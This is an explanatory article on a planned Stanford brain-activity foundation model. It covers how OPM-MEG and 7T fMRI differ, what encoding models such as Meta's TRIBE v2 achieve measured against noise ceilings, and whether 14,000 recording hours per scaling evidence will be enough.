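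Stanford's helmet has 144 sensors. Laura Gwilliams told Mayerhoff and Collins that this is, to her knowledge, more than any other OPM system. The lead is small at best, since the manufacturer QuSpin describes its *Neuro-1* as a system for "128+ sensors" that records 384 channels. Cooled machines often have more channels too. Jin and Wehbe (2025) used one with 306 in *Estimating Brain Activity with High Spatial and Temporal Resolution*.

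The number of sensors matters because researchers have to infer the currents inside the brain from the magnetic field MEG measures outside the head, and many different arrangements of currents would produce the same field. Jin and Wehbe divided the cortex into 8,196 possible sources. With 144 readings at each moment, researchers can't calculate the strength of every source without extra assumptions, such as that neighbouring patches behave alike.

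Kaestner described OPM-MEG as precise to a millimetre and a millisecond, but Chan reported that it has difficulty locating the source of a signal, which is one reason the project also needs fMRI. Chan's description better fits a person watching a film, because many brain areas are active at once. Kaestner's may hold for one strong source near the surface. Alem and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that technical problems had so far kept OPM-MEG's stronger signals from making locations more accurate. Signals from deep structures such as the hippocampus are especially hard to locate because so little of their field reaches the scalp. *Applications of OPM-MEG for translational neuroscience* lists the location of deep sources as still "under investigation".

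### One word in both scanners

Suppose a participant hears the word "dog" and then ten seconds of silence. The table shows roughly what each instrument would record. The times for the first response come from Alem's experiment with short tones. The later times come from the blood-flow studies above and from Jin and Wehbe, who matched each moment of a spoken story with the MEG signal up to 0.6 seconds later and the fMRI signal 2 to 8 seconds later.

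| Time after the word starts | OPM-MEG | 7T fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | A clear response from the hearing areas | No visible change |
| 0.1 to 0.6 seconds | A changing pattern as the brain processes the sounds and the meaning | No visible change |
| 2 seconds | The response to the word is mostly over | The signal in the hearing areas starts to rise |
| 3 to 4 seconds | Background activity | The signal peaks |
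| 6 to 7 seconds | Background activity | The signal has fallen to about half its peak |
| 10 seconds | Background activity | The signal is back near its starting level |

In ten seconds, an MEG sensor taking 1,000 readings a second would take 10,000 readings. An fMRI scanner that takes one image every 1.5 seconds would produce only six or seven images, but each would contain around 300,000 voxels, at a voxel size of 1.6 mm.

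MEG can reveal an order of events that fMRI cannot. Alem's team played tones to people's left ears and traced the response in one person. Allowing for a delay in the equipment, the right hearing area became active about 97 milliseconds after the tone, and the left one 17 milliseconds later. On an fMRI scan, activity on both sides would appear to rise together, but the scan would show much more precisely which patches of the hearing areas responded. The meaning of "dog" is harder to capture, since some of the areas involved lie near the sinuses, where 7T images are weakest.

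In real speech, unlike in this example, the responses to different words overlap. People say two or three words a second, so a listener would hear more than 20 words before the fMRI response to the first one had faded, and even the shorter MEG responses overlap. A single response is also hard to see in the noise, and the clean curves in Alem's study are averages of 148 tones. Stanford's participants will hear most words in a film only once or twice, so the model has to find patterns shared by many different moments. This is one reason the project needs so many hours of recordings.

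### What neither scanner records

Neurons send messages over long distances as spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. MEG mostly misses them because they are brief and their currents largely cancel out. According to the 2026 review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, the fMRI signal follows an area's input and local processing more closely than the spikes the area sends out. A bright voxel may therefore mean that a lot of information is arriving, even if little is leaving.

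The scans don't distinguish between types of cell either. Excitatory neurons make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory ones make them less likely. For *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* (2026), Zaldivar, Ives and colleagues used fine wires to record 157 neurons in five macaques during fMRI scans, in about a cubic millimetre of each animal's cortex. As the local fMRI signal rose, all 32 cells that looked inhibitory became more active, while about half of the 125 that looked excitatory became more active and the rest less active. A voxel's signal can therefore rise while one large group of its neurons becomes more active and another becomes less active. The monkeys were resting in the dark and the wires reached only one part of the brain, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

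The scanners also miss most chemical signalling. Dopamine and serotonin, for example, change how neurons respond, but neither scanner records their release. The MRI machine can estimate the average amount of a few chemicals in a block of tissue, but this requires a separate scan.

MRI can also trace large bundles of nerve fibres, a task well suited to Stanford's strong gradient coils, but it can't show which neuron connects to which. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains at least 4 km of axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, and about a billion synapses, according to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*.

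### Electrodes in or on the brain

Electrodes can record much of what the scanners miss, but only where a surgeon has put them. Fine wires like those in the macaques can pick up the spikes of individual neurons. In people, researchers more often use electrocorticography, in which electrodes lie on the surface of the brain. Each electrode records the combined activity of many cells, but it is close enough to locate that activity within millimetres and time it within milliseconds.

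Electrocorticography misses large parts of each brain because surgeons place the electrodes to find the source of seizures. The data that Jin and Wehbe used came from nine people with epilepsy, whose brains may not be typical. They had 1,268 electrodes between them and listened to one 30-minute podcast. Stanford's methods require no surgery, so researchers there can scan the whole brains of healthy volunteers for many hours.

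The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute hopes that a model combining both scans with behaviour will rival invasive recordings. Matching recordings from surface electrodes would be a large step, and matching those from single neurons would be a far larger one. Researchers could at least use recordings from patients to test the model's predictions at the electrode sites.

### What a model can learn from the scans

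If two different patterns of firing in a patch of cortex produced the same fMRI signal, magnetic field and behaviour, more recordings of the same kind would not show which pattern had occurred.

This is why a model fitted only to such scans can't explain how a drug acts on one type of cell. It could still learn to predict how the drug changes the scans if researchers trained it on recordings from people who had taken that drug or a similar one.

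Many other questions don't require recordings of single cells. A model could learn which brain areas respond to a scene, in what order, and how the pattern changes with the person's task. Researchers could also use it to choose the film clips most likely to distinguish between two theories of attention, then test its predictions on new volunteers in the same scanners.

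## How are neural networks trained to predict brain activity, and how well do they do it?

Meta's TRIBE v2, an encoding model of the whole human brain, predicts a group's average response to a film with a correlation of about 0.4 on its best test data, where 1 would be a perfect match. Whether 0.4 is a good score depends on how noisy the recordings are and whether the model is predicting one person's response or the average of many people's.

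### From a film to a predicted signal

To predict the fMRI signal in one voxel while a person watches a film, researchers first turn each second of the film into a list of numbers called features, written x(t) for second t. One feature might be the loudness of the soundtrack, and another might show whether a face is on the screen. Recent models use thousands of features, which researchers take from the internal activity of an AI network as it processes the same film. Such a network responds to objects, voices and the meanings of words, which would be hard to list by hand.

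Because blood flow is slow, the voxel's signal depends on what was on the screen several seconds earlier. The model therefore receives delayed copies of the features. With delays of three to six seconds, its prediction ŷ(t) is:

ŷ(t) = W₃x(t − 3) + W₄x(t − 4) + W₅x(t − 5) + W₆x(t − 6)

Each W contains one weight per feature, which determines how strongly that feature raises or lowers the signal after that delay. The computer chooses the weights that minimize the squared differences between the predicted and recorded signals. It usually adds a penalty for large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit noise.

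If the only feature is the face, x(t) is 1 while a face is visible and 0 otherwise. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 for delays of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and a face appears for one second at second 10. The predicted signal is 0.2 at second 13, 0.6 at second 14, 0.7 at second 15 and 0.3 at second 16, then returns to zero. Each voxel gets its own weights, so a voxel in the hearing areas would probably have face weights close to zero. The same arithmetic works for MEG, with delays in milliseconds.

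The researcher then tests the model on films it did not train on. The usual score is the Pearson correlation, r, between the predicted and recorded signals. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of the signal's variance that the prediction accounts for, so an r of 0.4 corresponds to 16%. The correlation does not depend on the overall size of the predictions, so a model that predicts every response at half its true strength gets the same score as one that predicts the correct strength.

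### The noise ceiling

When a person watches the same clip twice, the two recordings differ. The scanner adds noise, and the person may be sleepier or thinking about something else the second time. A model that receives only the clip cannot predict these differences, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The best score it could reach is called the noise ceiling.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, set out the standard calculation. It treats a recording as a repeatable signal plus random noise. If the signal has variance S and the noise has variance N, the ceiling for one recording is:

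ceiling = √(S / (S + N))

The fraction under the root is the reliability of the data, or the expected correlation between two recordings of the same clip. The ceiling is higher than the reliability because both recordings contain noise, while a model's prediction can be free of it.

If a voxel has a reliability of 0.5, the highest score a model can reach is √0.5, or about 0.71. A model that scores 0.4 reaches 0.57 of that ceiling, and squaring 0.57 gives 0.32. The model therefore explains about a third of the explainable variance, which is the part that repeats from one viewing to the next. A better model could explain the other two thirds.

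Two mistakes can easily make a model look better than this. Some researchers treat the reliability itself as the highest possible correlation, a mistake that van Bree and others exposed in 2025, according to Maier and colleagues. In the example, this would mean dividing 0.4 by 0.5 and reporting a score of 0.8. The other mistake is forgetting to square the score. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), which describes the first version of Meta's model, estimated the ceiling from two films that each participant had watched twice. The model's correlation was on average 0.54 of the ceiling, and the paper described this as 54% of the explainable variance, but the share of variance is the square of that ratio, and 0.54 squared is about 0.29.

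Averaging recordings raises the ceiling because the noise partly cancels out. When n recordings are averaged, N in the formula becomes N/n. In the example, the ceiling rises from 0.71 for one viewing to 0.82 for the average of two and 0.95 for the average of ten. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret unless its makers state how many recordings they averaged.

Estimating the ceiling is difficult too. Maier and colleagues found that several common methods underestimate it in various settings. For example, when repeated recordings come from different people, one method counts real differences between their brains as noise. A ceiling that is too low makes a model look closer to perfect than it is.

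The usual methods of calculating a ceiling also need repeated recordings. *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models* (2026) reports no ceiling, partly because its participants never saw the same test material twice. Stanford's participants will do each task once in the MRI scanner and once in the MEG helmet, but these don't count as repeats because the two machines measure different things. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to publish common tests for comparing models. To calculate ceilings for these tests, the team would probably have to show some clips several times in the same scanner, which would leave fewer hours for new material.

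### Learning from tasks or from brains

Researchers can get a network to predict brain activity in two ways. One is to train it on an ordinary task, such as naming the objects in photographs, and then compare it with the brain. They keep the trained network fixed and use the brain recordings only to fit the weights that connect its internal activity to each voxel. In an early use of this approach, Yamins and his colleagues showed in 2014 that such networks were better than hand-designed models at predicting activity in the visual areas that recognise objects.

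This approach can work with fairly few recordings because the network has already learned most of what it needs from photographs. But W can only recombine the information the network provides. For instance, a network that learned to name objects may have discarded information about their speed, and no choice of W can recover it.

The alternative is to train the network itself on brain recordings. It can then learn patterns that no ordinary task would teach it, such as how a response builds up over a scene, but this requires many more recordings. Stanford's Enigma Project trains its networks this way, on recordings from animals.

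Many recent models combine the two approaches. In TRIBE v2, networks trained on video, sound and text supply features to another network, which is trained on brain scans. Stanford's plan may also combine them, since the method it has named starts with video.

### Counterfactual World Modeling

Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, including senior author Yamins, introduced the method in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023). They cut two nearby video frames into small square patches. The network receives the whole first frame but only 1% of the patches in the second, and has to fill in the other 99%.

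Over a fraction of a second, most of a scene stays the same and a few objects move. The network can therefore build most of the second frame by moving parts of the first, if it can infer from the few visible patches how each object has moved. In one example, a horse and rider cross the picture while the camera turns. The network can infer the camera's movement from a single patch of background. A second patch shows where the horse and rider are, and further patches show the position of the horse's legs. To do this, the network has to learn that the patches of a horse move together, although nobody has labelled the horse.

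The method is called "counterfactual" because researchers change something in the trained network's input and see how the prediction changes. If they move one patch of the horse in the input, the other patches that move with it in the predicted frame reveal the horse's outline. If they add a small mark to the first frame, its position in the predicted second frame shows where that point of the scene has gone. Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, later applied the method to the physical behaviour of objects.

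*World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (Kotar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, also from Yamins's laboratory. The original network made a single best guess, which became a blurry average whenever a scene could continue in several ways. The new network, PSI, assigns probabilities to the possible contents of each patch. It works much like a language model, except that it can fill in the patches in any order. The team trained a PSI network on 1.4 trillion tokens, or small pieces, of internet video. They then used it to extract motion, depth and object outlines, turned these into new kinds of token, and continued training it on both old and new tokens. The new tokens improved its video predictions.

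In both papers, the networks learned from video, not brain recordings. Their counterfactuals are about scenes, such as what would happen if a horse moved left, so a network doesn't learn from them how a brain responds to perturbations.

Stanford has not disclosed how it will incorporate the brain recordings into the model. The team could leave the video network fixed and fit weights that predict the scans from its internal activity. It could also continue training the whole network on the scans, or turn the scans into another kind of token, which PSI's design might allow. The choice would affect how much data the model needs and how well it can adapt to one person. The institute has not published the architecture, the final size or the exact training objective either. It is also unclear how a method developed for silent pictures will handle the speech in Campaign 01.

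The project may not use the 80-billion-parameter network that Yamins's team tried for 24 hours. According to another version of Stanford's notice about that trial, the 30-day training run is for PSI-32B, which has 32 billion parameters.

### How TRIBE v2 works

Meta has published far more about its model. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe TRIBE v2 in a paper that they updated in May. For a clip of a dog barking on a beach, the model would proceed as follows:

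1. Twice a second, one network summarises the last four seconds of pictures and another summarises the sound. If someone in the clip speaks, a language model processes each word together with up to 1,024 words before it. All three are existing AI networks, and Meta did not change them.
2. The program compresses each summary to 384 numbers and joins them into a list of 1,152.
3. A transformer processes these lists in stretches of 100 seconds. The prediction for one moment can therefore depend on something that happened much earlier in the scene.
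4. A final layer converts the result into a predicted fMRI signal, once a second, at 20,484 points on the cortex and in 8,802 voxels deeper in the brain. The model allows five seconds for the blood to respond.

During training, the program randomly blanks out the pictures, sound or text to prepare the model for material that lacks some of these, such as silent films and podcasts. The model has a separate final layer for each training participant, because the same scene produces somewhat different patterns in different brains. One time in ten, the program instead uses a common layer for all participants, which later predicts the responses of people who were not in the training data.

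Meta's figure of 720 people covers both training and testing. The model was trained on about 450 hours of scans from only 25 people. More than half of those hours came from four people who watched the sitcom *Friends* and several films. The others listened to stories or watched three-second clips or silent videos. The model was tested on about 670 hours of scans from the remaining 695 people. The model's predictions for a typical brain are therefore based on a small number of heavily scanned volunteers. Testing it on hundreds of other people was valuable because it could have shown this to be a weakness.

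Meta advertised a "70x resolution increase" over similar models. The paper's model has about 29 times as many outputs as the first TRIBE, which predicted the average signal in 1,000 regions. More outputs don't make each one more accurate, and scores in the deeper regions were one-third to one-half of those in the cortex.

### Comparison with simpler models

D'Ascoli and colleagues tested whether the transformer helped by replacing it with a linear model, a weighted sum of the same features over nine seconds, much like the formula above. TRIBE v2 scored higher on every dataset. For the first version of TRIBE, they reported that removing the transformer lowered the average correlation from 0.31 to 0.23. Training a separate model for each of the four participants lowered it only to 0.29, so pooling participants' data helped less than the transformer did.

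The first version also won the 2025 Algonauts contest, which 263 teams entered. It had trained on six seasons of *Friends* and four films, and its results show how much a score depends on the test material.

| Test material | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.32 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.26 |
| *Princess Mononoke*, an animated film | 0.24 |
| *Planet Earth*, a wildlife documentary | 0.19 |
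| A silent Charlie Chaplin film | 0.17 |

A new season of a familiar show is an easier test than an unfamiliar kind of film. These are raw correlations, so some of the difference could also come from noisier recordings. The contest's winning team averaged 0.215 on the unfamiliar films and the fifth-placed team 0.206, though the leading teams had built different models.

For TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues removed slow drift from the fMRI signal, which can occur during a session for reasons unrelated to the film. They found that a model with a 100-second window could exploit this drift to raise its score in areas that are otherwise hard to predict. Removing it made the scores lower but more trustworthy. It also means that scores from the two versions of TRIBE are not directly comparable.

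The team then adapted TRIBE v2 to new people. They briefly continued training the model on half of each person's scans, an hour at most, and tested it on the other half. Its scores rose in every dataset, to between two and four times those of a linear model trained on that person alone. But a model trained from scratch on so little data is easy to beat. The linear model also improved when it was first trained on many people, so the transformer accounts for only part of the advantage. The result is still encouraging for Stanford, which will have far more than an hour of data from each participant.

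### Why it is easy to beat one person's scan

TRIBE v2 also did well in a comparison with human volunteers. For each film or story, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the scans of everyone in the audience. They measured how closely the model's prediction matched this average, and how closely each person's scan matched the average of the others. In the 7T recordings, the model's correlation with the group average was near 0.4, about twice that of the median person.

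The model has a large advantage in this comparison because its prediction contains no scanner noise. A single scan contains scanner noise, stray thoughts and that person's own way of responding to the film. Most of this cancels out when researchers average 176 people, which leaves mainly the response they share. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model captures more about the brain than a real scan can.

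A rough calculation can treat everything in a person's scan apart from the shared response as independent noise. If the median person's correlation with the group is about 0.2, the shared response makes up only 4% or 5% of the variance in one scan. Averaging 176 such scans removes most of the noise, giving a noise ceiling of about 0.94. A model that scores 0.4 therefore explains about 18% of the explainable variance. The average of only five people's scans would predict the group as well as that model.

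These figures are only approximate, because differences between people aren't independent noise and some brain areas respond much more similarly across people than others. They still give a fairer idea of the model's accuracy. A researcher planning an experiment could use TRIBE v2 in place of a small pilot study, which would save expensive scanner time. The model would be much less useful to a doctor who wanted to know how one patient's brain would respond.

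### Repeating old experiments on the model

A model that predicts brain responses to films well may not be able to replace volunteers in a controlled experiment, in which researchers change one thing and look for the effect. To test this, d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated several classic studies as in-silico experiments, with the model in place of the volunteers. They compared the results with real scans from Individual Brain Charting, a collection of standard brain-mapping tests.

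In the vision experiments, the researchers presented pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters for one second every eight seconds. For each category, they took the predicted response five seconds after the picture and subtracted the predicted response to the other categories. The remaining predicted activity appeared in the areas neuroscientists already associate with each category, including the fusiform face area for faces and the parahippocampal place area for places.

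The language experiments used sentences that a computer read aloud. The model predicted more activity on the left side of the brain for sentences than for lists of words. It also predicted more activity in Broca's area, which helps process grammar, for complex sentences than for simple ones. For speech, it predicted a response in the known language areas. One of the speech comparisons was easier than the other tests because the team could not obtain the original film and used clips from the collection that supplied most of the model's training hours.

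TRIBE v2 was trained only on moving pictures. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) describes still images as far outside its training data, which makes the model's success with faces and places more impressive. But the brain's responses to faces and places are among the strongest and best-known effects in neuroscience, and the team knew what to look for. An experimenter would want the model to predict less obvious effects correctly too.

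*Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 against an earlier study in which 20 people answered questions about bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts during fMRI. In that study, 14 clusters of cortex had responded more to one chart type than the other. Given the same charts, TRIBE v2 correctly predicted which type would produce the stronger response in 11 of the 14 clusters. Random guesses would do at least that well only about 3% of the time if the clusters were independent, though neighbouring brain areas rarely are. Some of the correct predictions rested on tiny differences, and the researchers could not compare the sizes of the effects.

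The original volunteers had to answer a question about each chart, but TRIBE v2 was given only the charts, because it has no straightforward way to take in a written question. Most of its correct predictions were in visual areas, where the question probably matters less. Stanford's plan to record people during different tasks addresses this weakness. d'Ascoli and colleagues say that their model treats the brain as a passive observer, with no behaviour and no sense of touch, smell or balance.

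### An audit of the model's maps

The brain's sensory areas are laid out like maps. Neighbouring points in a person's view activate neighbouring points in the visual cortex, and each half of the view is represented on the opposite side of the brain. The hearing areas are arranged by sound frequency, from low to high. An area called MT+ responds strongly to movement. Neuroscientists have confirmed these patterns many times, so a good model of the brain should reproduce them.

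*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) tested TRIBE v2 for topographic organization. The video network divides each frame into patches, but TRIBE v2 averages them before it makes a prediction, so a dog on the left of the screen produces almost the same features as the same dog on the right. Meta's team had warned that this averaging would probably harm predictions in the early visual areas.

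Strawa wrote down four hypotheses before running the model. Strawa expected the map of directions in the visual field to be missing and the response to motion to be in the right place. Something resembling a map of distance from the centre might appear, because larger rings change the picture as a whole. Strawa left the outcome for sound frequency open, because the model does not average its sound features over frequency but had learned mostly from speech and film soundtracks.

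The tests used the kinds of stimuli that researchers present to people in scanners: rotating checkerboard wedges, expanding rings, flicker on one side of the screen, moving and still dots, and rising and falling tones. Strawa analysed the predicted signals with methods adapted from real fMRI studies and compared the results with published maps of the human brain. To check that the analysis could find a map, Strawa first ran it on an artificial stand-in with known maps built in, and on another with no maps of position or frequency. The analysis found the maps in the first and almost nothing in the second.

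| Measure | Stand-in with maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger response to the opposite side of the view (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.05 |
| Match with the human map of visual direction (correlation) | 0.997 | −0.02 |
| Match with the human map of distance from the centre (correlation) | 0.99 | −0.13 at first, 0.44 to 0.76 with altered rings |
| Stronger response to moving dots in MT+ (effect size) | 3.95 | 4.31 |
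| Range of preferred sound frequencies (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.14 |

TRIBE v2 had no map of visual direction, even when Strawa changed the width of the wedges, the size of the picture and the soundtrack. The apparent map of distance appeared or disappeared depending on the shape of the rings, so the model was probably responding to some general property of the image, as Strawa had predicted. However, the predicted signals followed the rotation of the wedge more closely than expected, so some crude information about position may have survived.

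Motion was a clear success. MT+ makes up 0.42% of the cortex but contained 22% of the points that responded most strongly to motion. When Strawa removed the silent audio track from the videos, this share fell to about 11%, still far above chance.

The missing frequency map is harder to explain. Every part of the hearing areas responded most strongly to nearly the same frequency, even after Strawa adjusted the tones to sound equally loud. The cause could be the training material, the sound network or the way the model combines its features, and the audit can't show which. The model also has only about 45 points in the primary hearing area, so it could miss fine detail. The explanation for the missing visual map is likely but untested, because Strawa did not change the averaging step to see whether a map would appear.

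The audit shows that TRIBE v2 is unsuitable for experiments on where something appears or the pitch of a tone, although it may still work for experiments on faces or motion. It also shows that an average score can hide a basic failure. A model can predict much of the response to *Friends* without distinguishing left from right, because actors tend to be near the middle of the screen. Stanford's model could avoid the problem with vision, since the networks in Yamins's laboratory predict individual patches and so have to represent position. The team would still have to preserve that information when connecting the network to the brain recordings.

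### The mouse visual cortex

The model from Tolias's laboratory predicts the activity of individual neurons. Eric Wang, a medical student at Baylor College of Medicine, was the lead author of the study, which appeared in Nature in April 2025. Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function* reports that the training data came from 900 minutes of recordings. SynBioBeta's *Digital Twins of Mouse Brains Could Rewrite Neuroscience* describes how the team built a core model using data from mice watching films, then adapted it to each animal with little extra data.

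Earlier AI models of the visual cortex could predict responses only to the type of material they had trained on, according to Stanford Medicine. The new model predicted how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to other types, including still images. This is a stricter test than predicting responses to a new clip of the same type, and it resembles TRIBE v2's step from films to flashed pictures.

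The model also used neurons' responses to films to predict the locations, cell types and connections of thousands of neurons, though its training data included none of this information. The team could check these predictions because a related project, MICrONS, had imaged brain tissue from the same mice with electron microscopes. The researchers also used the model to refine a rule about wiring. According to Stanford Report (2025), neurons are more likely to connect with others that respond to the same thing, such as the colour blue, than with those that respond to the same part of the view.

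A model with a shared core and a small adjustment for each individual worked in mice, and TRIBE v2's results suggest that this also works for human brain scans. Stanford could use the same design for its 100 participants.

The predictions about cells are much less likely to carry over, because each voxel combines the signals of so many neurons. If half of them responded to leftward motion and half to rightward, a model could predict the voxel's signal perfectly without learning that there were two groups. In the mouse recordings, the two groups would be obvious, because each neuron has its own signal.

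People's brains also differ more in some areas than in others. Maier and colleagues note that responses vary substantially between people in higher-level areas such as those for language, where averaging across people whose brains don't line up anatomically can cancel out signals they share. The mouse model covers only the visual cortex, and what the animal sees drives much of the activity there. Stanford's model also has to cover memory and language, where much depends on what the person already knows or is thinking about.

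Stanford also could not check predictions about cells the way Tolias's team did. The team had microscope images of the neurons whose activity it had recorded, but nobody will have such images of the healthy volunteers' brains.

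## Are 14,000 hours of recordings enough?

Stanford plans to record about 12 times as many hours of brain activity as Meta used for TRIBE v2. But each participant would contribute only about twice as many hours as the people in Meta's dataset with the most recording per person, and some of those hours would be MEG rather than fMRI. If a model's accuracy depends mainly on the total hours, Stanford should be able to improve substantially on existing models, but the gain could be small if accuracy depends on the hours from each person.

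### How the hours add up

Meta used 1,118 hours of recordings, only 452 of them for training, according to d'Ascoli and colleagues. The training data includes 67 hours each from four people who watched *Friends* for Courtois NeuroMod, a Montreal project that scanned a few people for a very long time. By contrast, cbarbano's *Open-fMIND* gathers 322 public fMRI datasets in which the average person spent about half an hour in the scanner.

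| Recordings | People | Hours per person | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's plan, both scanners | About 100 | 140 | 14,000 |
| Courtois NeuroMod, as used for TRIBE v2 | 4 | 67 | 269 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset, participants who finished | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| Human Connectome Project films, as used for TRIBE v2 | 176 | 1 | 179 |
| *Open-fMIND* | 11,379 | 0.5 | 6,044 |

Stanford has not announced how it will divide the time between its two scanners. With an even split, each person would provide 70 hours of fMRI and 70 of MEG. Over ten campaigns, that is 7 hours in each scanner per campaign, or the length of three or four feature films. But together, a hundred people would produce 700 hours of fMRI in a single campaign, more than TRIBE v2's entire training set.

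The amount of different material matters too. The four Courtois participants watched the same films, so their 269 hours of scans cover only about 65 hours of video. If all of Stanford's participants watched the same films, once in each scanner, the model would learn from at most 70 hours of material. If everyone watched different films, it could learn from up to 7,000 hours. Shared films make it easier to compare brains, but a model trained on little variety will probably predict responses to unfamiliar kinds of film less accurately. It would be sensible to show some clips to everybody and divide the rest among the participants.

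### What a scaling curve shows

To draw a scaling curve, researchers train the same model several times on increasingly large portions of the recordings, then test every version on the same held-back material. For TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues increased the hours of recordings from each of the four Courtois participants. The test score rose with the logarithm of the hours and was still rising when they had used all the data. The first version of TRIBE had not reached a plateau either.

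If h is the number of hours per person, a logarithmic law gives the score r as:

r(h) = a + b log₂(h)

Here a is the score after one hour, and b is the gain from each doubling of hours. Suppose that a is 0.18 and b is 0.02, numbers chosen only for illustration. The score is then 0.20 after 2 hours, 0.30 after 64 hours and 0.32 after 128. Going from 64 to 128 hours adds 0.02, the same gain as going from one hour to two. To reach 0.40, each person would have to spend 2,048 hours in the scanner, nearly 15 times what Stanford plans.

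Such a law can't hold forever, because no model can score above the noise ceiling. Meta's data has no plateau up to 67 hours, so the curve must flatten somewhere beyond that.

Stanford's results are hard to predict from this curve, because it doesn't distinguish the effect of hours per person from that of total hours. Meta's team used the same four people throughout, so both grew together. If hours per person matter, the curve predicts almost no improvement, since Stanford's 70 hours of fMRI per person is hardly more than the Courtois participants gave. If total hours matter, Stanford's 7,000 hours would be nearly four doublings of TRIBE v2's training data. In the example, four doublings would raise the score by 0.08.

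### Where other curves flatten

The same logarithmic pattern appears in models of language. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Antonello and colleagues that found it in fMRI. The 2026 paper adjusted a language model using fMRI from people listening to stories, then tested how well it predicted recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. Each doubling of the number of stories again improved prediction by a roughly constant amount, with the largest gains where the model already predicted well. This is good news for Stanford because extra fMRI can teach a model something that also holds for a different kind of measurement.

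Other curves flatten sooner. The model in *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (2025) learns by filling in hidden parts of fMRI recordings, without knowing what the person was watching. Its training data grew from 110 hours (50 people) to 1,800 hours (880 people). The model kept improving, but more slowly than expected from its results on the smaller datasets. The experiment added people but kept the recordings at about two hours per person. The results may not apply well to an encoding model, which learns from the film as well as the scans.

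*A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) used recordings from more than 200 datasets and found that extra data helped larger networks more than smaller ones. When computing was held fixed, adding data improved performance on more tasks than enlarging the network did. Stanford already plans networks with tens of billions of parameters, so a shortage of brain recordings is more likely to limit it than network size.

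Training on more ordinary images doesn't remove this bottleneck. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, researchers trained more than 600 vision networks and compared them with the behaviour and brain activity of primates. With larger networks and more images, the match to behaviour kept improving, but the match to neural recordings levelled off. Yamins told Weiler in 2025 that his field had trained networks on tasks instead of brain recordings because it had nowhere near enough recordings.

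### More people, or more hours from each?

For a fixed number of scanner hours, a project can study a few people in depth or many people briefly. Stanford plans to record 100 people for 140 hours each, which would be unusually long for a group of that size. Research on which approach is better appears to conflict.

*Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) found that decoding improved steadily with more data from the same person, but only a little with more people. Decoding is the reverse of encoding, so the models used brain activity to predict which picture a person was looking at. The team, at Meta, combined eight datasets with 498 hours of recordings from 84 people. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the recording time, again with no plateau. In the largest group, who wore electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG),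 going from 24 people to 48 made no significant difference. In two small fMRI datasets, adding people even lowered the score.

Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained five types of network on four EEG datasets to detect abnormal recordings, stages of sleep or imagined movements. Once there were enough people, recording each one for longer usually helped very little. For sleep, two to three hours from each of about 35 people gave more than 85% of the achievable improvement. With the total amount of data held fixed, it mostly made little difference whether the data came from more people or from longer recordings of each person.

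Much of the conflict comes from how the models were tested. Banville's team tested each model on the people it had trained on, so learning each person's brain thoroughly helped. Mauricio's team tested on people the model hadn't been trained on, which requires it to account for how people vary. Recognising a stage of sleep is also much simpler than identifying a picture, so it needs less data per person. None of Banville's fMRI datasets included more than four people, so the results can't show the effect of going from four people to 100.

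A simplified calculation shows why both results make sense. Suppose researchers want to measure how strongly a patch of cortex responds to faces. The true response varies between people with variance B, and an hour of recording measures it with noise of variance W. With P people and H hours each, the expected squared errors are:

error for the average person = B/P + W/(P × H)

error for one participant = W/H

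If B is 1 and W is 10, again for illustration, three ways of spending 14,000 hours compare as follows.

| Design | Error for the average person | Error for one participant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 1,400 hours each | 0.101 | 0.007 |
| 100 people, 140 hours each | 0.011 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 people, 14 hours each | 0.002 | 0.714 |

Recording more people always improves the estimate of the average, while a better picture of one individual comes from more hours with that person. A network can do better than the last column suggests, because what it learns from one brain helps it predict another. TRIBE v2, for instance, adapted to new people with an hour of data or less.

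Yamins wants a model of the features people have in common, which is a reason to recruit more participants than the handful in the Courtois dataset. But a study with very many participants would leave too little time for each person to do ten campaigns in two scanners. Stanford's plan is a reasonable compromise, although nobody has yet tested a dataset with this balance of participants and recording time per person.

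The team could use its first campaign to check whether it has the right balance between the number of participants and the hours recorded from each. Mauricio and colleagues fitted their curves to at most half of the available people, and the curves usually predicted the results for 75% and 100% of them closely. Stanford could do the same after recording the first few dozen participants, varying both the number of people and the hours. It would need to test the model on participants it was trained on and on new ones, since the best design for one group may not be the best for the other.

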